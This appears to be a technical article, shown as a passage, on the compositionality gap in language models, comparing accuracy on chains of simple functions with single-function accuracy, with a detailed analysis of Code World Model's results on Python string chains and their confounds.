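# The compositionality gap in language models: accuracy on chains of simple functions compared with accuracy on each function alone

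## Composed functions and what single-function accuracy predicts

A language model may apply each of several simple functions correctly on its own but fail when a question chains them, so that the output of one function becomes the input of the next. This shortfall in accuracy is called the compositionality gap. Some loss is unavoidable because each added function is another step where the model can make a mistake. It is harder to determine whether accuracy falls faster with chain length than these added steps explain and, if so, why.

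Reversing the word "planet" gives "tenalp", then removing the vowels gives "tnlp", and then putting "ab" in front gives "abtnlp". Mathematicians write such a chain of functions as f(g(h(x))), with the function that acts first on the inside. Here, h reverses the word, g removes the vowels, and f adds the prefix.

Each of these is an atomic function, a simple operation that serves as one step of a chain. Its atomic accuracy is the share of correct answers a model gives on that function alone, using inputs the tester picks. Composition depth is the number of functions applied in sequence. The "planet" example has depth three, and a single function call has depth one. Depth can overstate how many steps change the value, since a second vowel-removing step would leave "tnlp" as it was. Effective depth counts only the steps that change the value they receive.

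Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" in 2022, when they tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-step factual questions. According to Khandelwal and Pavlick's *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), those models consistently failed to combine steps that they could solve separately.

### Answering at once and writing out the steps

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a unit from a fixed vocabulary, anything from a single character to a whole word. For each new token, the model processes all the text so far, usually through a fixed number of layers, and assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Software then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. How a string splits into tokens depends on the surrounding text. *Debugging code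 world models* (Rahmani, 2026) gives an example in which the characters "-." form one token when they appear alone, but that token is absent from the sequence for "a-.-.b".

If a tester asks for the answer to the "planet" chain immediately, the model has to work out the start of "abtnlp" before it outputs its first token, and it never writes "tenalp". Khandelwal and Pavlick test models this way. They give the model ten example inputs with their answers, then a new input, and leave no room for working. A model that writes out its steps (a chain of thought) can use each intermediate value it has written to compute the next one.

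*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses written-out string tasks, in which the target answer lists every intermediate value. One chain of depth five starts with "bnqi". The steps sort the letters alphabetically ("binq"), shift each letter three places along the alphabet ("elqt"), shift each three more ("hotw"), capitalize every second letter ("hOtW"), and move the last letter to the front ("WhOt"). A tester can mark all five values separately and so measure the in-chain step error, which is the chance that a step goes wrong inside a chain rather than when tested alone. If the model gave only a final string, the tester could mark only the chain as a whole.

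### Three yardsticks

The product baseline estimates accuracy on a chain by multiplying the model's accuracies on each function alone, assuming that errors are independent. For four functions at 90% each, it gives 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A model that scores 66% on such chains has therefore lost no accuracy to composition itself, since errors on the individual functions account for the whole drop from 90%. A model that scores 45% is about 21 points below the baseline.

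Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, join pairs of grade-school mathematics problems so that the answer to the first is a quantity in the second. If a model's accuracy on the two sets of problems is S₁ and S₂, its expected accuracy on the pairs is S₁ × S₂. Their "reasoning gap" is the observed accuracy minus that product. Most of the models they tested scored below the product, and cheaper models had gaps 2 to 12 times worse than those of more expensive models in the same family, despite similar or only slightly lower scores on single problems.

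*R-HORIZON* (2025) extends the same calculation to longer chains by multiplying the measured pass rates of the individual problems. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, solved 87.3% of the problems from that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition, when given them one at a time. On dependent chains of five problems, with credit only if all five answers were right, it scored 24.6%. Raising 0.873 to the fifth power gives 51%, a rougher estimate than multiplying each problem's own rate, but one that shows the size of the shortfall. Reasoning errors may not explain the whole shortfall, because models given several problems frequently stopped after answering only some of them, and a comparison with the product does not separate unfinished answers from wrong ones.

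Small errors in measuring single-function accuracy grow with the length of the chain. A model that applies a function correctly 85% of the time might easily score 95% on a short test. Over four steps, 85% accuracy predicts 52% success, while 95% predicts 81%. Because errors compound, long chains also require high accuracy at each step. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that check each intermediate result and retry after a rejection. In its worst-case analysis, no finite number of retries guarantees 90% reliability over N steps unless the error rate among accepted results is below 1 − 0.9^(1/N), which is 2.6% for four steps and about 0.1% for a hundred.

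The conditional failure rate is calculated from individual items rather than averages. It is the share of composed questions that a model gets wrong among those whose parts it answers correctly. Suppose a model answers both parts correctly for 80 of 100 two-step questions, and gets 60 of those 80 right when the parts are composed. The rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. The 20 questions with a part the model got wrong are excluded, so not knowing a part isn't counted as a failure to combine parts.

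*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models on 20 two-step factual chains. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered both individual steps correctly for every chain but only 12 of the 20 composed questions. Its conditional failure rate was therefore 40%, whereas the product baseline would have predicted no failures. When the composed questions were rephrased, it answered 14 correctly, a failure rate of 30%, so the rate also depends on wording. The typical mistake across the three models was to stop after the first step, for instance by giving "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country.

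A conditional failure rate above zero roughly indicates a defect in composition when the steps draw on stable factual knowledge, but not when they succeed by chance. Suppose a model gets any step right 90% of the time, independently on each attempt. Even after passing both parts once, it would fail 19% of the two-step chains, as the product baseline predicts. Zero is the better baseline for the conditional failure rate when a correct answer to a part reflects something the model reliably does, and the product baseline is better otherwise.

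The union bound requires the fewest assumptions. When a model executes the functions one at a time and passes each output to the next, the final answer can be wrong only if at least one step fails. The probability of this is never more than the sum of the steps' separate failure probabilities within the chain, whether or not the failures are independent. If four steps each fail 10% of the time inside the chain, the chain's error is at most 40%, so its accuracy is at least 60%. A step counts as correct here if it applies its function correctly to the value it received, even if that value was already wrong, as when a model correctly reverses a misspelt word.

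Shin and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for procedures that combine a model's answers to smaller questions. The total error is at most the probability that at least one of those answers is wrong, plus the probability that the rule for combining them fails even when they are all right. In their example, a rule for adding 1160 and 2245 splits each number in half, adds 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, and joins the results into 33105. Both smaller sums are right, but the rule ignores the carry, so the final answer is wrong (it should be 3405). In a chain like f(g(h(x))), the second term is zero because the notation means that each function's output is passed to the next.

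Unlike the product, the bound can show that some steps fail more often in a chain than they do alone. Suppose four functions each have 90% atomic accuracy, and a model that writes out its steps scores 40% on chains of them. The chain error is 60%, so the in-chain step errors must average at least 15%, compared with 10% for the functions alone. Overlap between errors cannot explain this difference. The inference doesn't apply to a model that answers at once, because it produces no separate step results whose errors could be summed.

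### Where the product baseline misleads

The table shows how much chain accuracy can vary with the overlap between errors when each step remains 90% accurate inside the chain. It assumes that any wrong step makes the final answer wrong.

| Steps at 90% each | Errors never coincide | Errors independent (product baseline) | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 4 | 60% | 66% | 90% |
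| 10 | 0% | 35% | 90% |

Shin and colleagues use the ten-step case to illustrate how little component accuracy alone determines chain accuracy. If ten components are each 90% accurate, the chain's accuracy can be anywhere from 0% to 90%. For short chains of accurate steps, though, the range extends much further above the product of the step accuracies than below it. With four steps at 90%, chain accuracy can be up to 24 points above the product or 6 points below it, depending on how much the steps' errors overlap.

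Errors tend to coincide when some inputs are easy for every step and others are hard for every step. Suppose four functions each succeed on all short common words but on only 80% of long random strings, and the inputs are split evenly between the two. Each function then has 90% atomic accuracy. Chain accuracy is 100% on the words and 0.8⁴, or about 41%, on the strings. The overall chain accuracy is therefore about 70%, while the product of the four atomic accuracies is about 66%.

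Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the extreme version with a coin. If two steps both succeed on heads and both fail on tails, each is right half the time, the product is one quarter, and the true success rate is one half. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the product is still one quarter and the truth is zero. For two steps with accuracies p₁ and p₂ whose outcomes have correlation ρ, the probability that both succeed is

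p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

At 90% each this comes to 0.81 + 0.09ρ, so a correlation of one half raises accuracy from 81% to 85.5%.

They also measured the effect in ALFWorld, an environment where a model gets an observation after each action, and in chained question answering. In ALFWorld, step outcomes were positively correlated in both models tested, and the product of the step accuracies understated the chance of an error-free run at every length beyond a few steps. The evidence from question answering was much weaker, with a small positive correlation in one of four conditions. The step accuracies were measured within the runs, so when an early error causes later ones, the later errors lower the product even though the run stopped being error-free at the first mistake.

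The probability that every step succeeds is exactly the accuracy of step one, times the accuracy of step two among runs where step one succeeded, times the accuracy of step three among runs where the first two succeeded, and so on. The product baseline replaces each of these in-chain accuracies with an atomic accuracy from a separate test, so it can be wrong when the two differ.

Average accuracy can also mislead when a model is better at some functions than others. If it scores 100% on three functions and 60% on a fourth, its average is 90%, but a four-step chain that uses each function once should succeed 60% of the time, and a chain that avoids the weak function should never fail. A chain's accuracy therefore depends on which functions it uses, not only on its depth. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a related argument that a small fraction of "key" tokens accounts for most of the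 risk of error, so accuracy over a long text depends more on how many key tokens it contains than on its length.

A later step can also erase an earlier mistake. Suppose the task is to reverse "planet" and then remove the vowels, and the model writes the reversal as "tanelp" instead of "tenalp". Removing the vowels still gives the correct answer, "tnlp". Masked errors like this raise chain accuracy, in principle even above the accuracy of the weakest step. The union bound still holds, since it only sets an upper limit on the error rate, but the product of the step accuracies underestimates how often the final answer is right.

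In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on synthetic grade-school problems in which a program can check every written line. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid steps. Some mistakes don't affect the answer because the wrong number is later multiplied by zero, and zeros are common enough in these problems that always answering "0" scores about 15%. The 31.6% also includes mistakes that never changed a number, because the checker rejects a line that uses the wrong quantity even when that quantity happens to have the right value.

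These effects mostly raise chain accuracy relative to the product of the single-function accuracies. The main factor that lowers it is that a step often receives harder inputs in a chain than in the atomic test. Suppose a model reverses six-letter words correctly 95% of the time and twelve-letter strings 75% of the time, and can write a string twice in a row with 98% accuracy at either length. In an atomic test on six-letter words, the product is 93% regardless of the order of the functions. Reversing "planet" and then doubling it should succeed about 93% of the time. If the model doubles it first, it then has to reverse "planetplanet", and accuracy drops to about 74%. The order can also raise accuracy, for example when removing vowels first leaves fewer letters to reverse.

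The surrounding text can make a step harder even if its input stays the same. Hosseini and colleagues found that several models solved the first problem of a pair less often than they solved it alone, although it didn't depend on the second problem in the prompt. Even among pairs where the model had just solved the first problem, some models were less accurate on the second than on that problem alone, often because they overlooked a detail. Measuring how much of a shortfall comes from harder inputs therefore requires rerunning the atomic test on the values that chains produce, and even that leaves out the effect of the surrounding text.

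## Measured accuracy on chains of Python functions

These yardsticks require testing the same model on the same functions, both alone and in chains. Rahmani did this in 2026 with Python functions and Code World Model (CWM), which writes down the values of a program's variables as it works through the code. In a chain of five functions, CWM therefore writes down the result of each one. It still got only a quarter of the five-function string chains right, although it ran the same functions correctly about 95% of the time on their own.

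### How CWM works through a program

Meta released CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model with downloadable weights, in September 2025. In *CWM*, Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) presented it as a testbed for the idea that a model of code should learn what a line does when it runs as well as what code looks like. They executed more than 120 million Python functions, recorded the local variables after each line, and trained the model to predict those records from the program text. In a trial with smaller, 8-billion-parameter models, adding such records to the training data raised accuracy at predicting the outputs of short Python functions from 44.6% to 73.9%.

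CWM learned to write execution traces, which consist of frames. Each frame names an event (a function call, an executed line, a return or an error) and quotes the line of source code involved. Frames for calls and executed lines also list the local variables, with dots in place of any value that hasn't changed, and frames for returns give the returned value. CWM generates the whole trace as ordinary output, without a Python interpreter, so both the lines of code and the values are predictions and can be wrong.

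One of Rahmani's depth-three prompts starts from the string "qgjucy". The program applies func_14, which puts a hyphen between neighbouring characters, and then applies func_12 twice, which makes characters alternately lower and upper case. In a correct trace, CWM records the call to func_14 with "qgjucy", the result "q-g-j-u-c-y", the call to func_12 with that result, and so on until the outermost function returns. Each intermediate string therefore appears at least twice, as the output of one function and as the input of the next. (The hyphens happen to push every letter into a lower-case position, so both calls to func_12 return their input unchanged and the effective depth is one.)

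The number of intermediate steps a trace shows for a function depends on the function's code. An explicit loop adds new frames on every pass, and the trace may build the string one character at a time. A built-in operation, such as joining characters with a separator, adds only a single result, so the model has to write the whole new string in one step.

After the trace, the model copies the final value into a one-line answer between two tags. Rahmani ran the Python code to get the correct answers and counted a chain as right if the final value matched. The prompt included the definition of every function in the chain and a worked example of a trace, so CWM did not have to recall what func_14 does. The published results for chains cover only final answers, so the error rate of a step inside a chain has to be calculated.

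### The string chains

Rahmani used a library of 25 string functions that Yuan, Chen and colleagues wrote for *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). The functions have meaningless names such as func_16 so that a model cannot guess what they do.

Rahmani first tested CWM on each of the 25 functions alone, using 10 inputs per function, and kept the 15 that it got right at least 90% of the time. The average atomic accuracy on those 15 was 95.3%, or 143 correct answers out of 150. Since CWM could miss at most one input per kept function, it must have missed one on seven of them and none on the other eight.

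The 15 string functions in the study's appendix are simple. They add a prefix or suffix, insert a separator, reverse the order of words, shift letters along the alphabet, remove vowels or turn them into digits, alternate upper and lower case, collapse repeated characters, or delete non-letters. Two rotate a string and two repeat it, with different code for the same job. Another tries several ways of getting a digit into a string, but the first, adding "1" at the end, already works. Shin and colleagues later reduced the same library to 21 functions by dropping those that duplicated another or left most inputs unchanged.

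Rahmani generated 100 random chains of the 15 functions at each depth. The table compares the results for depths two to five with three calculations. The product baseline is 0.953 raised to the power of the depth. The implied accuracy per step is the nth root of the observed score, where n is the depth. The last column is the chain's error rate divided by its number of steps, which comes from rearranging the union bound in the previous section.

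| Depth | Correct, with 95% sampling interval | Product baseline | Implied accuracy per step | Lowest possible average in-chain step error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% (66–82%) | 91% | 87% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 58% (48–67%) | 87% | 83% | 14% |
| 4 | 39% (30–49%) | 82% | 79% | 15% |
| 5 | 25% (18–34%) | 79% | 76% | 15% |

Accuracy is about 16 points below the product baseline at depth two and 54 points below it at depth five. In a post accompanying the paper, Rahmani also plotted the observed scores against a baseline computed from atomic accuracy, and the scores fall far below it.

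Averaging the accuracies of the individual functions introduces little error here, because all 15 functions scored between 90% and 100%. Even a chain of five functions that each scored 90% should succeed 59% of the time.

A more serious concern is that the 95.3% average rests on only 150 calls. Its sampling interval runs from about 91% to 98%, and using the same calls to choose the functions and score them probably inflates the average slightly. If the true average were 91%, the baseline at depth two would drop to about 82%, which is the top of the interval for the observed score. The depth-two result alone is therefore weak evidence of a gap. At depth five, the same assumption still predicts about 61%, while the observed interval ends at 34%, a difference too large for sampling error to plausibly explain.

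The implied accuracy per step also falls as the chains get longer, from 87% to 76%. Each drop between neighbouring depths could be noise, but the whole decline probably isn't. If steps succeeded as often in five-function chains as in two-function chains, about 49% of the five-function chains would have come out right. The observed figure was half that. Adding a second function therefore lowers accuracy more than the atomic scores predict, and later functions seem to have a larger effect still.

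### Where the missing accuracy went

The way errors overlap cannot explain the shortfall. CWM got 75% of the five-function chains wrong, so by the union bound, the error rates of the five steps inside the chain must add up to at least 75%, an average of at least 15% per step. CWM failed on the functions alone 4.7% of the time. Allowing for sampling error in both figures, the average error rate is at least 13% per step inside the chain and at most about 9% alone, so the conclusion still holds, but by a smaller margin.

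Fifteen percent is also a very generous minimum, because it assumes that no chain contains more than one mistake. A more realistic figure comes from looking only at steps that CWM reaches without an earlier mistake. The accuracies of these steps multiply to the share of chains with no mistakes, which can't be higher than 25%, since every such chain ends in a correct answer. The geometric mean of these accuracies is therefore at most about 76%, compared with about 95% for a function alone.

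A chain that contains one mistake has already failed, unless a later function happens to erase the error. A wrong intermediate string may well confuse the model and lead to more mistakes later in the chain, but those mistakes cannot lower the score. An explanation of the score therefore has to account for why the first mistake comes so early.

Both calculations assume that a chain fails only when one of its functions does. A chain can also fail because the model exceeds the limit of about 4,000 tokens, or because it completes a correct trace but copies the last value incorrectly into its answer. If each of the five steps failed only 4.7% of the time, step failures could spoil at most 23.5% of the chains, and these other errors would have to spoil more than half of the chains to explain the results. The atomic tests required the same copying, and all sources of error there came to 4.7% together.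 Copying and token-limit errors are presumably more common in chains, which tend to produce longer strings and traces, but they would have to be more than ten times as common as in the atomic tests to explain the whole gap.

The gap in this experiment therefore comes mostly from a rise in step error. Combining the steps adds no errors of its own, but a step involves more than transforming a string. The model must also call the correct function next and copy its input accurately, and a mistake in either counts as a step error here. On long lists of variable swaps, CWM's main failure was writing a command that did not appear in the program.

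### Seven other kinds of data

A rise in step error could come from nesting functions in general or from something particular to strings. Rahmani tested this with the Composition Zoo, a set of depth-five chains on boolean, bitwise, arithmetic, character, list, set and dictionary values. Each category had five functions of one argument. CWM was tested on 10 random, unseen chains per category and got all 70 right.

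The next table lists sample functions from six families, with strings in the first row for comparison. The worked chains are illustrations built from the study's functions.

| Family | Sample functions | A chain of depth five |
|---|---|---|
| String | alternate the case; remove vowels; add a prefix; rotate; insert a separator | "planet" → "pLaNeT" → "pLNT" → "abpLNT" → "pLNTab" → "p-L-N-T-a-b" |
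| Boolean | not x; x or False; x differs from True; x and True; x itself | True → False → False → True → True → True |
| Bitwise | flip the lowest three bits; set the bit worth 8; shift left; keep the lowest four bits; shift right | 5 → 2 → 10 → 20 → 4 → 2 |
| Arithmetic | negate; halve, rounding down; absolute value; double; remainder after division by 10 | 13 → −13 → −7 → 7 → 14 → 4 |
| Character | next letter; three letters on; previous letter; five letters on; unchanged | y → z → c → b → g → g |
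| List | append 0; reverse; prepend 1; drop the last item; drop the first item | [4, 7] → [4, 7, 0] → [0, 7, 4] → [1, 0, 7, 4] → [1, 0, 7] → [0, 7] |

The set functions add or remove the numbers 1 and 2, or keep only members of {1, 2, 3}. The dictionary functions set, delete or increase an entry under a fixed key.

Ten chains per category is a small sample. If CWM had 95.3% accuracy per step on list functions, for example, and errors were independent, it would get ten out of ten about 9% of the time. A perfect score in one category therefore can't establish that its steps are more reliable than string functions tested alone. The 70 chains together give a more precise estimate, with a sampling interval from 95% to 100%. Sampling error can't explain the difference between these results and those on the string chains, because a model that solved a quarter of its chains would get ten out of ten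 about once in a million attempts.

So nesting five calls does not by itself raise CWM's step error to 15% or more. If it did, fewer than half of the 70 chains should have been correct, assuming independent errors. Rahmani concluded that "Functional composition is not a bottleneck for CWMs" and attributed the failures to string representation, proposing that each transformation can change how a string splits into tokens, which makes the next transformation unreliable.

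The first half of that conclusion is well supported, at least for nested calls that the model traces one at a time. CWM can track which function comes next and pass one function's result to another, five times in a row.

The second half requires a larger inference, because changing the data type also changed the functions and the amount of text in each value. Three of the five boolean functions return their input unchanged. CWM was perfectly accurate on chains of characters, which involve shifting letters along the alphabet much as one of the string functions does. A character in Python is just a string of length one, so CWM's difficulty is with strings of several characters rather than with text in general. Token boundaries would explain this, since a single letter has no boundaries to shift, but so would length, since a longer string gives the model more characters to get wrong.

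### Errors on ordinary code

Rahmani also tested CWM on programs that were not built from chained functions, and CWM again had trouble with strings. The main benchmark was CruxEval-O, which asks for the output of a short Python function on a given input. According to *CRUXEval* (2024), the language model Code Llama wrote candidate functions when given the name of a Python standard library function, and the final benchmark contains 800 of them. The second benchmark was HumanEval, a 2021 collection of problems that normally tests whether a model can write programs. Rahmani instead gave CWM finished programs and asked it to simulate them on 723 inputs.

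CWM answered 85.0% of the CruxEval-O questions correctly. It got 114 wrong, and the remaining six traces hit the token limit before reaching an answer. On HumanEval it scored 91.4%, with 32 wrong answers and about 30 unfinished traces. Traces go unfinished because the format can require hundreds of records of the variables for a program with nested loops.

The 85.0% is lower than the 94.3% that Meta reports for CWM on the same benchmark, mostly because the model reached its answers differently. For the higher score, Copet and colleagues let CWM reason in ordinary language, which took 1,164 tokens on average. When they had it write an execution trace instead, it used 497 tokens and scored 87.7%, or 88.0% when it always chose the most probable next token. Meta's trace score is still about three points above Rahmani's, and the six unfinished traces can account for less than one of those points.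 Different prompts could plausibly explain the rest. Meta's prompt began directly in the trace format, inside the function under test, whereas Rahmani's explained the format at length, wrapped the call in a second function and asked for a separate answer line at the end. Confirming this explanation would require a direct comparison of the two prompts.

Meta's own figures also show a quite different pattern of errors on ordinary code. On average, 96.9% of the recorded states and 96.5% of the commands in a CruxEval trace exactly matched the true ones. A trace of 497 tokens has room for roughly twenty frames. If the errors in the states had been independent, only about half of the traces would have been free of them, yet 88.0% of the final answers were right. The errors must have clustered in a minority of traces or left the final answer unchanged. Some clustering is expected, because a wrong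 value that stays in memory makes every later state that repeats it wrong.

Strings make up 46% of the correct outputs in CruxEval-O but 73% of the wrong answers. In HumanEval, they make up 17% of the outputs and 44% of the wrong answers. Converting the study's percentages back into counts, excluding unfinished traces, gives the error rate for each type of output.

| Type of output | CruxEval-O, wrong answers | HumanEval, wrong answers |
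|---|---|---|
| String | 83 of 371 (22%) | 14 of 124 (11%) |
| List | 10 of 197 (5%) | 8 of 178 (4%) |
| Integer | 13 of 97 (13%) | 6 of 228 (3%) |
| Boolean | 4 of 49 (8%) | 2 of 139 (1%) |
| Dictionary | 0 of 67 | 0 of 5 |
| Other | 4 of 19 (21%) | 2 of 49 (4%) |

CWM got string outputs wrong three to four times as often as all other outputs combined. The HumanEval comparison is based on only 14 string errors, but the difference is in the same direction as in the larger CruxEval-O sample.

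Many of these errors involve a single operation in a short program. Asked to strip certain characters from the end of a string, CWM answered "XQuery 2.2" where Python gives "XQuery 2.". In another program that should have produced the reversed digits "641524", it wrote "61452", which is one digit short. Such mistakes occur without deep nesting, which fits Rahmani's view that strings themselves are hard for CWM. They don't fully explain the chain results, because the atomic screen had already removed the string functions that CWM handled badly alone.

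The type of the output also doesn't always show what went wrong. Of the 69 library functions that seeded the benchmark, 47 are string methods, so a program can work entirely on text and then return a number. In one such case, CWM had to count the characters whose first and last positions in a string differ. It answered 11 instead of 10, which the table counts as an integer failure. Another program deletes items from a list while looping over it, which makes Python skip some of them, and then returns a string. CWM's wrong answer counts as a string failure, even though the catalogue of errors in Rahmani's appendix lists the changing list as the cause.

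## Whether a function is harder inside a chain than alone

CWM scored 95.3% on single string functions and 25% on chains of five, but the two tests differed in more than chaining. Rahmani had picked the functions for their high scores. In the chains, the functions received longer inputs, some steps had nothing to change, and a token limit may have cut traces short. Each of these confounds could create or hide a gap, whether or not chaining itself lowers accuracy. Most are too small to explain the shortfall or would have narrowed it, but the change in inputs could in principle account for all of it.

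### Selection on ten inputs

Rahmani kept a function if CWM got at least nine of ten inputs right. With so few inputs, a function that CWM gets right only 80% of the time still has a 38% chance of being kept, with a recorded score of 90% or 100%.

| True accuracy | Chance of passing | Average recorded score after passing |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15% | 92% |
| 80% | 38% | 93% |
| 90% | 74% | 95% |
| 95% | 91% | 97% |

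The bias makes atomic accuracy look too high, which raises the product baseline and exaggerates the gap. The scores allow a rough correction. Eight of the kept functions had perfect scores and seven had one miss. If all 15 are equally hard, a true accuracy of 92% is most likely to produce that split among functions that pass. The baseline then drops from 91% to 85% at depth two and from 79% to 66% at depth five. On this estimate, selection accounts for about 6 points of the 16-point gap at depth two and 13 points of the 54-point gap at depth five.

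The correction uses only 15 scores, so its interval is wide, from about 81% to 97%. At 81%, the baseline for five functions would be 35%, not far above the observed 25%. But if CWM's accuracy were 81% on all 25 functions in the library, only about ten should have passed, and 15 did. The true average would have to be 76% to explain the whole depth-five score, and at 76% the chance of 15 passes would be roughly one in two thousand.

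Selection also inflates the atomic score by the same amount at every depth, so it can't explain why the implied accuracy per step falls from 87% to 76% as chains get longer. Rahmani generated 100 fresh single calls alongside the chains, and a score on those would be free of the selection bias, but the results table omits it because it starts at depth two.

### Longer and stranger inputs

Three of the 15 functions can lengthen a string a lot. Two repeat it, and one puts a separator between neighbouring characters, which turns six characters into 11, then 21, then 41 over three applications. Three more add a prefix, a suffix or a digit. Chains also produce unusual strings, with mixed case, digits in place of vowels, or the same block of letters twice in a row. A few functions make later steps easier by deleting characters, but the inputs probably get harder overall, which would make models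 look worse at composing functions than they are. Difficulty with length may already have affected which functions passed the screen. The library of Yuan and colleagues includes a function that wraps every character in quotation marks, tripling the string's length, and it is not among the 15 that passed.

Other models do get worse at simple operations as inputs grow. *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (2025) found that accuracy at deleting characters tends to fall as words get longer. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with up to 32 billion parameters, the size of CWM. Without a reasoning mode, accuracy at counting the characters in an English word fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so this drop doesn't separate the effect of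 length from that of how a word is split into tokens.

The problem also appears in arithmetic. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on adding two random numbers of equal length, with 100 problems at each length from one to 100 digits. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except one that could run code. Most models already got a noticeable share of problems wrong at 20 digits.

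Even copying gets harder as the text gets longer, and an execution trace involves a lot of copying. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings made up of two symbols. Accuracy fell with length, often to well below 50%. Repetition also lowered accuracy. In one test, the researchers repeated a block of four to ten symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then flipped some symbols at random. The fewer they flipped, and so the more repetitive the string, the less often the models copied it correctly.

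Wen and colleagues think models copy partly by position and partly by context. To copy by context, a model finds where the last few characters it wrote appear earlier in the text and writes whatever came next there. This works for "planet". In "planetplanet", the first "net" is followed by another "planet" and the second by the end of the string, so a model that relies on context may stop too early or carry on too long. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) recorded both mistakes, and an empty answer, when Qwen3.5 models tried to copy one character repeated 300 times. CWM's two repeating functions also create repetitive strings, but usually much shorter ones, so the copying studies show the direction of the effect on CWM but not its size.

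Unfamiliar letter sequences seem to matter less. For five of their tasks, Larni and colleagues paired English words with random lowercase strings of the same length. Across all six tasks, they found a clear difference in 25 of 197 comparisons between English and random inputs. The random inputs were easier in 23 of those 25. Meaningless strings like "qgjucy" therefore don't obviously make the tasks harder, although random lowercase letters don't test the effect of hyphens, mixed case or repeated blocks.

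A rough calculation suggests that longer strings alone don't explain CWM's 25% accuracy on five-function chains. Assume that each step is equally likely to use any of the 15 functions, and that CWM is 95.3% accurate per step until a function lengthens the string and less accurate from then on. If only repeating and inserting separators count as lengthening, 41% of the chains reach their last step without it, and CWM should solve 79% of those. These solved chains would make up 32% of all chains, so accuracy would exceed the observed 25% even if CWM failed every step after a lengthening one.

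If adding a prefix, suffix or digit also counts as lengthening, a single accuracy of 57% for steps after any lengthening fits CWM's scores at depths two to five. It predicts 76%, 56%, 39% and 26%, each within two points of the actual score.

So harder inputs could explain the curve. The fit is weak evidence that they do, because any lasting change that two functions in five make to a string would produce the same curve. It also seems unlikely that a short prefix would cut accuracy from 95% to 57%. It is more plausible that several kinds of change add up, with long or repetitive strings lowering accuracy the most. Testing this requires scores on the strings that chains produce, but Rahmani's paper reports chain accuracy only by depth.

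### Steps that change nothing

Rahmani's "qgjucy" example chains three functions, but only one of them changes the string. CWM still has to copy the 11-character hyphenated string in the other two steps, which is presumably easier than changing it. Chains like this make accuracy at depth three higher than it would be if every function changed the string.

Steps that leave their input unchanged are common. Reversing the order of words has no effect on a random lowercase word, and nor does deleting non-letters. Collapsing repeated characters leaves "abc" unchanged, along with about 82% of random six-letter strings, by my count of the possible strings.

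The two vowel functions have nothing to act on in about 28% of the inputs. Averaged over the 15 functions, more than a fifth of first steps leave the input unchanged.

Most of this effect cancels out in the comparison with the baseline, because the same functions were idle just as often in the atomic test and contributed to the 95.3%. The exception is idle steps created by chaining, such as removing vowels twice or adding a digit to a string that already has one. These make chains easier than the baseline assumes, so they reduce the measured gap and cannot explain it.

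### Easier families and small samples

Two other confounds affect the comparison between strings and the seven other kinds of data, on which CWM got every five-function chain right. These confounds don't affect the string gap, because it compares accuracy on string chains with accuracy on single string functions.

The boolean chains were much easier than their depth suggests. Three of the five boolean functions return their input unchanged, and the other two both swap True and False. The answer therefore depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and a five-function chain contains two on average. A guess is right half the time, and two mistakes cancel. If each step had a 15% chance of producing the wrong value, a five-function boolean chain would be right 58% of the time, compared with 44% for a string chain of the same length in which mistakes never cancel.

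The set chains also contain many steps that do nothing. After a chain has added or removed the number 1, half of the later calls that add or remove it have no effect. All but one of the character functions change their input, but the value is always a single letter. Every function in these families is also a single line of code, whereas several string functions contain loops and one searches recursively for a way to add a digit. The atomic screen accounts for the difficulty of that code on short inputs, but a loop takes more passes over a longer string, which leaves more chances for an error.

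With ten chains per family, a perfect score could still reflect a true accuracy as low as 69%, or 93% per step. For all 70 chains together, the lower limit is 95%, or about 99% per step. Nesting therefore lowers accuracy little when the values are small and the functions are easy. We don't know whether it would lower accuracy more on list functions as hard as the string functions. A fairer comparison would apply the string operations to lists of single characters, such as rotating, repeating or filtering the six letters of "planet" as a list.

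### The token limit

Rahmani's results table gives a limit of about 4,000 tokens for the string chains, half the limit for the other tests, but Rahmani's accompanying post mentions a limit of 32,000 instead. The table lists unfinished traces separately for CruxEval-O and HumanEval but not for the string chains. Correct and incorrect answers for the string chains add up to 100%, so any chain that ran out of tokens presumably counts as wrong, which would exaggerate the gap.

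Few chains are likely to come close to the limit. Meta's CruxEval traces used roughly 25 tokens per frame, and five one-line functions need about 20 frames. A loop that handles one character at a time may need three frames per character, so a string of 30 to 50 characters could reach the limit. To get a string that long from six letters, a chain generally needs at least two lengthening functions before the loop. If each step is equally likely to use any function, only about 4% of five-function chains meet this condition, and no two-function chain does. The limit may lower accuracy by a few points at depth five, but it can't explain a shortfall of 54 points, or one that already appears at depth two.

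### Chains with tighter controls

Shin and colleagues removed several of these confounds when they adapted the same library. Each of their chains starts from a string of four to ten lowercase letters. Every intermediate value must be 1 to 96 characters long, so a chain can double a ten-letter string three times but not four. Every function must also change the final answer.

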